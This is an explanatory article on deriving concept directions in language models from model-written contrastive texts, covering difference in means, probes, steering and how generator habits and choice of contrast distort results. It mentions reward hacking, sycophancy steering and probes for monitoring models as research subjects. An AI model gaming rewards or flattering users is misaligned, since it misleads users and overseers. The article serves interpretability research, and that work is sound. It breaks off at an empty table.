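# Finding concept directions with text written by language models, and detecting the generator's biases in them

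## What a concept direction is, and why language models write the data

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty, fear or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers use these directions to monitor what a model represents as it reads or writes, and to change its output. To compute one, they need a contrastive dataset of texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite, another concept or nothing in particular. Each side is called a pole. For many concepts nobody has collected such texts, so researchers have a language model, the generator, write them. They then run the texts through the subject model, whose internals they are studying and which may also be the generator. The resulting direction depends on what the generator wrote, including patterns the researchers didn't ask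 for.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Models with eight or nine billion parameters, a common size in this research, have roughly 30 to 40 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is a few thousand numbers long in models of this size. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's activations. Each list can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, which researchers call activation space.

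A single number in the list rarely has a readable meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts correspond instead to directions, so that a step in one direction means "more of this concept", largely regardless of the starting point. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". About the same step therefore leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs.

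How far this holds is still unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, on which all features are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but each positive result covers only the feature and model tested. Results can also depend heavily on how the feature is defined. When researchers looked for the state of the board inside a model of the game Othello, a linear classifier told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece" instead. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.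 Anyone who builds a concept direction therefore assumes that the model represents that concept as a direction, and has to check this for each concept.

### Difference in means, probes and steering

The simplest way to compute a direction is to subtract one average from another. The researcher records the subject model's activations at one layer for every text, usually reducing each text to a single point by averaging over its tokens or by taking one chosen token. The difference in means is then:

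v = (average activation on the positive pole) − (average activation on the negative pole)

Suppose a model had only two numbers per text, and the researcher had two honest texts and two deceptive ones.

| Text | Activation | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (4, 1) | 13 |
| Honest 2 | (6, 3) | 21 |
| Deceptive 1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Deceptive 2 | (3, 0) | 9 |

The honest texts average (5, 2) and the deceptive ones (2, 1), so v = (3, 1). The last column gives each text's dot product with v, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The first text scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13.

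A direction used this way, to read a concept off the activations, is called a probe. A threshold of 12, halfway between the scores of the two averages, sorts all four texts correctly. A researcher can also train a probe by fitting a linear classifier to the two poles and taking the direction it learns, which usually differs somewhat from the difference in means.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive text above a random negative one. Here every honest text scores higher than every deceptive one, so the AUROC is 1. Guessing would give 0.5. If the researcher tests the probe on another deceptive text at (4, 3), it scores 15, which is higher than the first honest text's score. Five of the six honest–deceptive pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.83.

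Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If another set of texts had produced the direction (3, −1), its cosine with (3, 1) would be 0.8. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0, so a cosine of 0.4 is far above chance even though the two vectors still point in quite different directions.

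In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the same vector, v, to the activations while the model runs, and the later layers use the changed activations. Adding v once to a text at (2, 2) moves it to (5, 3) and raises its score from 8 to 18. In a real model, if v represents honesty and the model uses that representation, adding v should make the answers more honest, and subtracting it should make them less so. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe shows only that the activations correlate with the concept. However, the change may involve more than the intended concept.

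### From collected examples to written ones

The method began with images, when Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* whether an image classifier relied on concepts that people would recognise, such as stripes in recognising zebras. They collected pictures of striped things, in some experiments as few as 30 from a search engine, and trained a linear classifier to separate them from random pictures. This gave them a "concept activation vector". They then shifted the network's activations for zebra pictures slightly along that vector and counted how often the zebra score rose.

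Two of their observations apply equally to text. First, the procedure always produces a vector, even from a randomly chosen set of images. To guard against meaningless vectors, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts that gave consistent results. Second, a vector can pick up other things the examples have in common. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits and the vector had picked up business dress along with the job.

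In language models, researchers moved towards pairs of texts that differ as little as possible. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extracted directions for truthfulness, emotions and power-seeking, among many others. For a concept, they showed the model a passage and asked how much of the concept it contained. For a behaviour such as honesty, they compared a prompt that called for the behaviour with a reference prompt that did not. As the direction, they mostly used the main axis of variation among the differences between paired activations, rather than the difference in means. They found that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough.

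Some of those examples already came from a language model. In one test, Zou and colleagues used the truthfulness direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A direction from five question-and-answer examples written by a Llama 2 chat model averaged 60.6% accuracy across three model sizes, compared with 56.8% for a direction from fifty examples in an existing science exam dataset. Generated examples avoid human annotators' bias, which Zou and colleagues saw as an advantage, but the generator has biases of its own.

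In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made each pair from a single multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the other letter. (Later papers often cite this work under its first author's earlier surname, Rimsky.) The rest of the prompt was identical, so it should cancel in the subtraction. They averaged the differences over 290 to 1,000 pairs to get a vector for each of seven behaviours. When they added the sycophancy vector, the model told a user who proposed eating only dessert at every meal that it was a great idea. When they subtracted the vector, the model explained why it could not recommend the diet.

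Even with this tight design, the activations reflect more than the behaviour. The researchers could always separate them by whether the answer was "A" or "B", so if "A" had usually been the sycophantic choice in a dataset, the direction would have partly represented the letter. People had written most of the questions, but GPT-4 wrote the hallucination and refusal sets because the researchers needed new ones.

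The sycophancy questions came from an earlier project, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic first released in December 2022. It produced test sets for 154 behaviours. For most of them, one model wrote statements that a person with a given trait would agree or disagree with, and a second model kept the examples whose labels it rated most likely to be correct. The sets were built to test what models say, but their hundreds of texts on each side of a named contrast can also be used to find a direction in a model's activations. Crowdworkers who checked samples from 133 of the sets judged 95.5% of the labels correct.

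They also noticed that some labels had less varied examples than others, and that most statements expressed only a strong version of the trait. For one set, Perez and colleagues had asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would agree or disagree with. The "disagree" statements were largely claims such as "I support slavery", which nearly everyone rejects. The labels were accurate, but the set mostly separated ordinary opinions from repugnant or absurd ones, so a direction computed from it would have had little to do with Parfit.

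### Why generated text took over

Language models write the data mainly because many of the concepts researchers now care about have no labelled corpus. Film reviews come with star ratings, which researchers can use to build a dataset for positive and negative sentiment. Nothing comparable exists for "genuine goal pursuit" versus "reward hacking", where an AI system earns credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) define that contrast in two sentences, about one agent that works toward the objective and another that exploits the reward system. They then have a language model write the stories. Perez and colleagues had earlier made the same point about testing, that existing sources often have nothing on a behaviour that has only just appeared in models.

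Writing the pairs by hand takes long enough to limit a study to a handful of concepts. Generating them with a language model removes most of that limit, because each additional concept needs only a short description. Generation is also cheap. Scherbakov and colleagues paid around $500 for 1,036 concept pairs, or about $0.48 per pair. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares methods for detecting and steering concepts, put the cost below $0.00006 per example. They used 144 training texts for each of 500 concepts, which comes to less than a cent per concept.

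Generating text also gives researchers control that they don't have with an existing corpus. For example, they can ask a language model for two stories with the same characters and setting that differ only in whether someone lies, although the resulting stories may differ in other ways too.

### What else a direction can contain

A confound is a property other than the one under study that differs between the groups being compared. If someone times one brand of running shoe on a dry track and another on a wet one, the times reflect the track as well as the shoes, and more laps under the same conditions will not separate the two effects. A contrastive dataset has the same problem if the honest texts are longer than the deceptive ones, more formal, or more likely to end with a lesson, because the subtraction keeps whatever differs on average between the poles. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025)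 argue in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* that irrelevant features of the dataset enter directions found with either trained probes or difference in means, and that complex concepts such as sycophancy are affected most.

High accuracy does not rule this out. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, difference in means detected concepts in generated text with an average AUROC of 0.942, the best of the dozen methods they compared. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the subject model's activations, reached 0.914, even though the test set included texts that used a concept's words in a different sense. Word counts are partly a legitimate signal, because texts express concepts through words and many concepts in that benchmark were close to being particular words or phrases. But since a classifier can score this well without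 the model's activations, a high score on generated text is by itself weak evidence of what the model represents.

A high score also doesn't identify a single direction. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from eight stories per pole and found that they separated new stories well, with median AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the subject model. Yet two vectors for the same concept, each from its own eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47, so many different directions seem able to separate the stories. With 500 stories per pole the cosine rose above 0.99, so most of the disagreement was sampling noise. But more stories from the same source reproduce its consistent habits as faithfully as they reproduce the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues also caution that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Anyone who builds or judges such a vector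 therefore still has to work out what it has captured, even when it separates the generated texts.

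## Choosing the contrast that defines the concept

To find a direction for calm with a difference in means, a researcher needs texts about calm people and a second set of texts whose mean is subtracted from theirs. The concept's name determines only the first set. The choice of the second matters as much, because the subtraction removes only what the two sets share. Descriptions of the method often don't specify what the second set should contain. In *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, these negative texts may be either opposite to the concept or independent of it. Those two choices can produce quite different vectors, both labelled "calm".

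Researchers mostly use one of four contrasts.

| What they subtract | What mostly cancels | What survives besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about a named opposite, such as anxiety | Whatever both poles share, including the fact that both are emotional | A component pointing away from the opposite's own content |
| The average over many sibling concepts, such as other emotions | Whatever the siblings have in common | An offset that depends on which siblings are in the set |
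| Neutral texts | General features of language, and the format if both sets use the same one | Whatever all the related concepts share, such as being emotional at all |
| Answers to the same questions under the opposite instruction | The topics of the questions | Side effects of the instructions, such as a change of tone |

### Calm in two coordinates

Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or energetic it is). Suppose a model represented emotions with only these two numbers and placed calm at (0.6, −0.6), meaning pleasant and low in energy.

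| Subtracted from calm | Average of what is subtracted | Resulting direction |
|---|---|---|
| A set of calm and four negative emotions, two at (−0.8, −0.6) and two at (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.52, −0.12) | (1.12, −0.48) |
| A set of calm and four emotions at (0.8, 0.6) | (0.76, 0.36) | (−0.16, −0.96) |
| Anxious, at (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.6) | (1.0, −1.2) |

The texts about calm are the same in every row. With mostly negative siblings the direction is mainly valence, and with cheerful, energetic siblings it is almost pure (low) arousal. The cosine between those two directions is only 0.24. As a probe, the low-arousal direction would even give a gloomy, listless emotion at (−0.8, −0.6) a higher score than calm itself, 0.70 against 0.48. (Including calm in its own average makes no difference to the direction. It only shortens the vector.)

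Naming an opposite fixes the reference point, but the researcher still has to choose which opposite to use. Calm minus anxious combines valence and arousal. If calm is at (0.6, −0.6) and excited is at (0.6, 0.6), with valence first and arousal second, then calm minus excited is (0, −1.2), which has no valence component.

### The average of sibling concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made the best-known use of a sibling average in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories through the same model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Every emotion had stories on the same topics, so the topics should largely cancel, along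 with everything else that emotional stories have in common.

The resulting vectors had a sensible layout. Emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosines, partly because vectors measured from their own average sum to zero and so cannot all point the same way. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first direction correlated with rated valence at 0.81 and the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

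This approach works for concepts that have no obvious opposite, such as nostalgia or bread. For single words, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) subtracts an even broader average. It takes the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" plus the word and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated common nouns, which cancels the effect of the request itself. The vectors for different words had a mean cosine of 0.03 but a standard deviation of 0.28, so many pairs were far from perpendicular. When no matched counterexamples exist, another common fallback is to subtract the average of the entire dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This removes general tendencies of the model but makes the result depend on what else is in the dataset.

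### Neutral texts

Subtracting neutral text requires neither an opposite nor a list of sibling concepts, but it leaves in everything that separates emotional writing from unemotional writing. In the two-coordinate example, suppose we add a third number that is 1 for any emotional story and 0 for neutral text. Calm minus neutral is then (0.6, −0.6, 1), and an emotion at (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 1). The third number raises the cosine between these two directions from −0.99, which is almost exactly opposite, to 0.09.

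In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) subtracted activations on neutral text from activations on texts for 20 emotions, using models of up to eight billion parameters. Opposite emotions did not have a negative cosine in any model. Happy and sad had a cosine of 0.32 in one model, and loving and hostile had a cosine of 0.18 in another. Jeong points to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to lie in a narrow cone whatever the text, and concludes that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models. But Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions, not neutral text, so the choice of contrast may explain much of the difference in results. Any peculiarity of the neutral texts also enters every emotion vector with the same sign, which raises the cosines between them, and one of Jeong's two methods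 used only three neutral passages.

Results from two other small models support this reading. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and used neutral texts only to remove unrelated variation from the emotion vectors. They then applied principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting the average vector. The first axis correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Small models can therefore have a clear valence axis, even if the cosines between vectors measured against neutral text don't show it.

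A researcher can also make the neutral texts resemble the positive ones. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In a pair for ambition, Jake announces that he is aiming for a million followers, while Sarah posts that her followers need to see something. Sentence structure and much of the topic should cancel, leaving the contrast between ambition and its absence. This differs from the contrast between ambition and, say, contentment.

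### The case for named opposites, and against

Scherbakov and colleagues built their vectors from named opposites and rejected the sibling average for two reasons. First, they argue, most of the other emotions are negative, so a vector for calm largely follows the general positive–negative axis instead of the contrast between calm and anxious, and its meaning shifts whenever the list of emotions changes. Second, when a generator writes about each emotion independently, the calm stories may differ from the rest in topic, register or plot, and removing components found in neutral text only partly corrects this. In their own dataset, the generator first writes a shared setup and then one story for each pole, keeping the same cast and progression.

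The vectors do depend on the list of emotions, but how much is less clear. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion study on Google's Gemma 2 27B with the same 171 words and new stories from Claude. A slim majority of the emotions, 93 of 171, fell on the negative half of the model's valence axis. The vectors are measured from the average of the set, so this count shows how lopsided the list is, not how far its average lies from neutral. The emotions lay no further towards the negative side than human ratings predicted, so the tilt came from the word list. Valence also accounted for only 27% of the variation among the vectors. The calm vector that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude seems to mix low arousal with pleasantness, since it promoted "relax" along with "enjoyed" and "amusing", and suppressed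 "desperate" and several swear words.

Hollowell did find that the choice of emotions matters elsewhere. When the analysis used only the 45 emotions with human ratings, the second axis no longer tracked arousal. This result concerns the axes of the whole set, though, and a single emotion's vector could be more stable.

Using named opposites doesn't get rid of valence either, because people often choose opposites that set something good against something bad. In the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, the strongest shared component is again valence, with 23–25% of the total in each of three models. The vector for earning trust versus breaking trust lies close to this component, with a cosine of 0.90. The percentages are not directly comparable with those for emotions, because the concepts differ.

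A researcher can also undo the choice of reference later. Subtracting the sibling-average vector for anxious from the one for calm cancels the average and leaves calm minus anxious. With the negative siblings in the example, calm is (1.12, −0.48) and anxious is (0.12, 0.72), so the difference is (1.0, −1.2), the same as before. Subtraction cannot give independently written stories a common cast and plot, so the argument about matched stories is the stronger of the two, although the shared topics in the emotion study already address part of it. Sofroniew and colleagues expect some confounds from the dataset to remain.

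However, an opposite brings in content of its own. Scherbakov and colleagues contrast self-preservation with selflessness, and in their English stories the phrase "right thing" appears in 19 of 200 selfless stories and in none of the self-preserving ones. Subtracting the selfless stories can therefore give the self-preservation direction a component that points away from moral duty, even though someone who runs out of a burning building has done nothing wrong. Matching the setups does not help, because the talk of duty comes from selflessness itself.

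The same thing can happen in steering. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards calm on a calm–fear direction and asked whether the future would be better or worse, its answer began "I'm excited to share" and described collaboration and innovation. The answer is optimistic and not fearful, but it isn't especially calm. This single example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The better contrast depends on what the direction is for. To tell calm from anxiety, a researcher should subtract anxiety, preferably using matched stories. To tell calm from other emotions in general, subtracting the sibling average is more suitable, provided the list of siblings is balanced and published with the result. For a concept like nostalgia, which has no obvious opposite, picking one would probably add more unwanted content than it removed.

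### Opposite instructions

Researchers who study how a model behaves, rather than the topics it reads about, often have the subject model answer the same questions twice under opposite instructions. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues used five pairs of instructions and 100 questions per concept, which gave 500 differences to average. Because each question appears on both sides, its topic largely cancels. The effects of the instructions remain, and may include more than the intended trait. For example, an instruction to be cruel could also make answers shorter. If researchers record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, the difference may partly represent the instruction's wording.

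A negative instruction can ask for the opposite of a trait or for its absence. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a named opposite for each trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which covers 240 traits such as "speculative" and "acerbic", instead tells the model to suppress the trait. Suppression avoids having to invent an opposite for "acerbic", but how a person without that trait sounds then depends on the model.

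Even a fixed pair of instructions may not produce one stable contrast. Robertson and colleagues found that for some concepts, the difference pointed in a consistent direction within each question but rotated from one question to the next, so the average mixes several directions. Concepts with more rotation tended to have lower best steering scores (a correlation of −0.46). A researcher can check for this before steering by computing the direction separately for each question and comparing the results.

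### What a written definition settles

"Calm" could mean a surgeon's composure in an emergency or the relaxation of an afternoon in a hammock. The surgeon's composure exists alongside a threat and contrasts with panic, while relaxation might contrast with stress or excitement. A definition specifies which meaning the researcher intends, which helps them choose both sets of texts.

In most of these projects the definition is short. Scherbakov and colleagues drafted one or two sentences per pair with help from language models, then finalised them. They also give these sentences to the judge that scores steered answers, so that it assesses the intended contrast and not its own reading of the label. In Robertson and colleagues' work, a person defines each concept and GPT-5 expands the definition into instructions and questions. Their companion page, *Concept definitions*, lists 20 concepts treated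 this way. Abdelwahab and colleagues define each concept as a set of features and give the same definition to the model that writes the examples, the model that labels them and the people who check the labels. They revised the labelling prompt until the model's labels matched people's on more than 90% of at least 360 examples.

The generator fills in whatever the definition leaves open. For instance, the guidance for genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking doesn't specify whether the cheater is a person or a machine, whether they feel guilty, or whether anyone finds out. If the generator usually writes about cheaters who feel guilty, guilt becomes part of the direction.

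Sofroniew and colleagues gave the generator, Claude, only the emotion word, so the stories reflect what Claude associates with each emotion. This suited their purpose because they were studying Claude's own concepts. Hollowell ran Claude's stories through Gemma instead, and by Hollowell's account the resulting vectors captured how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it in fiction. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. A check like this catches stories about the wrong emotion, but it doesn't show which version of an emotion, such as calm, the generator prefers.

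The generator's version of a concept can affect the result. Van der Ben and colleagues gave two generators the same 171 emotion words and ran both sets of stories through both subject models. With Apertus's stories, the second axis had a correlation with arousal of at most 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, the correlations reached 0.45 and 0.41. They suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not test this, and each emotion had only nine stories per generator. Gemma's stories gave the better result in both subject models, so the difference probably comes from the stories rather than from a model recognising its own writing. A researcher who needs the direction to capture arousal would do better to ask for it in the definition than to rely on the generator to include it.

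## Prompting a language model to write the texts

If a prompt asked only for stories about grief and stories about pride, a language model would probably set many of the grief stories at funerals and many of the pride stories at graduations. The difference in means would then partly separate funerals from graduations. Most of the instructions in a good prompt therefore concern things other than the concept, such as the topic, the characters and the words to avoid. Published recipes for emotion stories, paired stories and persona vectors handle these differently, and some researchers use pairs of single sentences instead.

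### Emotion stories

For their emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues used one prompt with blanks for a topic and an emotion. They used it to request several separate one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. The full set had 205,200 stories, 1,200 per emotion.

The topics are short premises, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" and "An athlete is asked to switch positions". Every emotion is paired with every topic, so a topic such as funerals cannot appear mostly in the texts about grief. The generator also has to write about a calm person in situations that would upset many people. In one published example, a man learns that his colleagues have called off his surprise party, and he turns to the three reports he has due next week.

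Using the same topics for every concept fixes the premise of a story but leaves the plot open. One topic is about someone who finds their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the version for "desperate", the character is a man whose rent check has bounced and who has come to sell his belongings. The topic doesn't explain why he would be desperate, so the generator added money trouble. Another desperate character has lost his job and spent the family's vacation fund. "Bankrupt" is among the five words that the "desperate" vector promotes most. That could come from plots like these, or the model may associate desperation with bankruptcy anyway.

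The prompt also banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and required the generator to convey the feeling through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without this ban, the word "nervous" would appear in most of the stories for that emotion and few of the others, and the direction might represent the word more than the emotion. But the ban doesn't always work. One of the five published stories for "calm" describes a man's posture as "relaxed", which is close to a synonym and is also one of the 171 emotions.

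A generator that is banned from naming a feeling has to show it, and it tends to use the same few physical signs. Of the five published stories for "surprised", two describe a slack jaw and two others describe an open mouth. Two of the five nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans. These gestures are legitimate signs of the emotions, but they are also surface cues that may appear nearly as regularly as the banned word would have. A researcher could reduce this repetition by also banning the most common gestures, or by asking for some stories written only in dialogue.

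The prompt also asked for variety, with no continuity between stories, no repeated turns of phrase, and a mix of first-person and third-person narration. If the lonely stories were mostly in the first person and the hostile ones mostly in the third, both directions would also reflect the narrator's point of view. However, asking for a mix doesn't set the proportions, so the generator may use different ones for different emotions. Assigning the point of view in the prompt, as with the topic, would prevent this.

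Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the model's activations on each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. This drops roughly the first third of a 120-word story. That part often does little more than introduce the premise, so including it would mainly dilute the emotion in the average.

Another limitation of stories is that the main character's feelings usually match the mood of the whole scene. To separate one speaker's emotion from another's, Sofroniew and colleagues also had the generator write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned to each speaker. In these dialogues, an angry person can talk to a calm assistant, so a direction for the assistant's anger need not include the person's.

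### Paired stories

To match characters and events as well as topics, Scherbakov and colleagues put both poles into one request. Their procedure for each pair of concepts has four steps:

1. The researchers write one or two sentences of guidance that define the contrast.
2. The generator receives the names of the two poles, the guidance, a genre and a language. It writes ten setups, each with a protagonist, a situation and constraints that both stories must respect.
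3. For each setup, it writes one story per pole, with the same cast and the same progression of events. The prompt asks for 200 to 400 words per story, or 600 to 1,200 characters in Mandarin.
4. The researchers repeat this for every combination of ten genres, five languages and two generators.

Each pair has 10 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole, so the 1,036 pairs have 2,072,000 stories in total. The generators were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both much larger than the models Scherbakov and colleagues studied, which have eight or nine billion parameters.

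Like the shared setup, the common word range helps to match the poles, although one pole could still be consistently longer within that range. Genre would cancel even if the dataset contained only diaries, because both poles of a pair appear in every genre equally often. But a direction from diaries alone might capture how honesty looks in a diary, often as a confession. News reports, memos and fables express honesty in other ways, and what they have in common with the diaries is more likely to be the concept. Similarly, a stock phrase in English has no exact counterpart in Russian or Mandarin, so averaging over five languages weakens it, but an idea that the generator expresses in every language will survive. Using two generators dilutes habits that only one of them has.

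Scherbakov and colleagues also checked how often stories contain the name of their own pole. For the median pair, none do. This is limited evidence, because many of the names are phrases such as "genuine goal pursuit", which a writer is unlikely to use by accident, and because the check doesn't detect synonyms.

Using the same two worked examples in every request could introduce new patterns. One was a speech in Russian about universal versus privileged access, and the other was a diary in Japanese about investigating causes versus assigning blame. The generator has few chances to copy phrases directly, since Japanese isn't one of the five languages and Russian is only one of them. But it could imitate how the examples contrast their poles, which would affect all 1,036 pairs. Rotating the examples would be an easy precaution.

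The generator also writes the two contrasting stories in a single response. This makes it possible to match the stories, but it may also encourage exaggeration, such as a saint in one story and a villain in the other. The generator writes the second story with the first in its context, so researchers who use this design should alternate which pole comes first.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a different approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for traits that a model shows in its own answers, such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the researcher supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused the procedure for ten personality traits. It runs as follows:

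1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring out the trait, along with a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. Half of the questions are for computing the vector and half for testing it.
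3. The subject model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. A judge scores the answers with the rubric. In the original procedure, Chen and colleagues kept only the answers that matched their prompt.
5. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer and take the difference in means.

Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers for each combination of prompt and question. With twenty questions and five prompts, that makes 1,000 answers per pole before filtering.

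Asking the same questions for both poles of a trait keeps the topic the same. Using five pairs of prompts makes the result depend less on the wording of any one instruction. Averaging activations over only the answer excludes the instruction's tokens, although the instruction is still in the model's context. The judge removes answers in which the subject model ignored its instruction. This matters most for traits that conflict with the model's training, because if the model refuses to act cruelly, its kind answers would otherwise be counted as examples of cruelty.

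Filtering can also undo some of the matching. Suppose the subject model writes cruel answers about cooking but refuses to write them about illness. The judge would remove the answers meant to be cruel about illness and keep the kind ones, so illness would appear mostly on the kind pole and become part of the direction. To prevent this, a researcher can drop a question from both poles when too few answers remain on either one.

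The biggest difference from the story recipes is that the subject model writes the text. The direction therefore reflects how that model itself shows a trait, which is useful for monitoring its answers. The language model that writes the prompts influences the text only indirectly. Feng and colleagues found that steering still worked when a model with about one billion parameters wrote the prompts, though somewhat less well. But the instructions may still affect the length or tone of the answers. Because each subject model writes its own answers, a difference between two models' vectors may come from the texts as well as from how the models represent the trait.

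The description of the trait can also bring in unwanted content. Feng and colleagues describe a "self-interested" personality as competitive, skeptical and direct. A direction built from this description will probably include bluntness, even though selfish people can be evasive. Similarly, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes its risk-seeking persona as someone who decides quickly and its cautious persona as someone who weighs the downsides, which mixes risk-taking with haste, a different trait that often accompanies it in people.

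Kocielnik and colleagues wrote five templates, such as "Adopt the persona of someone deeply ___", and filled the blank with either the risk-seeking or the cautious description. The two sides therefore share the same sentence structure, which isn't guaranteed when a language model writes each prompt from scratch.

In the same project, Kocielnik and colleagues show that an instruction can carry a simpler cue than the trait it is meant to elicit. Their models played a game in which turning over more cards earns more points but raises the chance of a loss. In one pair of system prompts, one prompt told the model to flip as many cards as possible and the other told it to flip very few. A direction from this pair could represent risk or just large numbers. When they removed a set of such shortcuts from their vectors built from task instructions, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on how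 the models played. Some of what they removed may have been part of the concept of risk, because taking more risk in this game means choosing a larger number. A researcher could separate risk from large numbers by adding tasks in which the risky choice is the smaller number.

### Short pairs that differ in one place

Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single element a minimal pair. For example, Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice pairs that differ only in the letter of the answer. A language model can write such pairs quickly, and they are short enough for the researcher to check easily that nothing else differs.

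*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that can call tools, to write the pairs whenever a user names a concept. Its instructions specify 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for one marked word. The example for gender is "The doctor said she would call back", paired with the same sentence using "he". One tool runs the sentences through the subject model and returns the activations at the marked word, and another computes the difference in means.

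The instructions also require the agent to vary the sentences from pair to pair. Some should be questions and some statements, the pronoun should appear as subject, object and possessive, and the people should have different professions. If the agent wrote 25 sentences of the form "The doctor said she would", the direction could depend on how the model represents a pronoun after "said". The agent must avoid stereotypes so that the direction doesn't pick up cultural associations along with gender.

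A direction computed from the activations at the changed word includes gender and any other differences between the words "she" and "he". A researcher could instead take the activations at a later word that both sentences share, such as "back", where any difference must come from information carried forward from the pronoun.

Pairs that look minimal may still differ in two ways at once. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) computes directions in an image generator's text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. When the pairs for age contrasted young women with old men, moving along the resulting direction made the people in the images older and also changed their gender. Checking each pair separately might not reveal this problem, because a young woman and an old man do differ in age; it becomes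 obvious only when someone reads through the list and notices that the old people are all men. To avoid it, Ekin and Gandelsman ask the language model for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and average only over the words that express the concept, here "young" and "old".

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) keeps the beginning of each text the same and gives it two endings, one with the concept and one without. In the example for giraffes, a woman looks out of the window and sees "an elegant tall", followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". Both endings have the same grammatical form, but giraffes, unlike clouds, are also alive and on the ground, so a single pair mixes these properties with the concept. Dixon and colleagues therefore average over many pairs. They also adjust for the length of each ending and give every pair equal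 weight, so that no single pair dominates. They use the result to score how strongly other texts express the concept, not to compute a difference in means, but the same precautions apply to both.

For several of their vectors, Kocielnik and colleagues made the measured text identical on both poles. They placed opposing descriptions of a person, such as someone who gambles and someone who refuses to, before the same 16 neutral passages, then recorded the activations on those passages. Any difference in the activations therefore comes from the descriptions. That difference still includes the effects of everything in the descriptions besides the trait, and the model may represent the trait weakly while reading an unrelated passage.

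### What each recipe controls

The recipes mainly differ in how much they fix and how much they leave to the writer.

| Recipe | Who writes the text | What stays the same across poles | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
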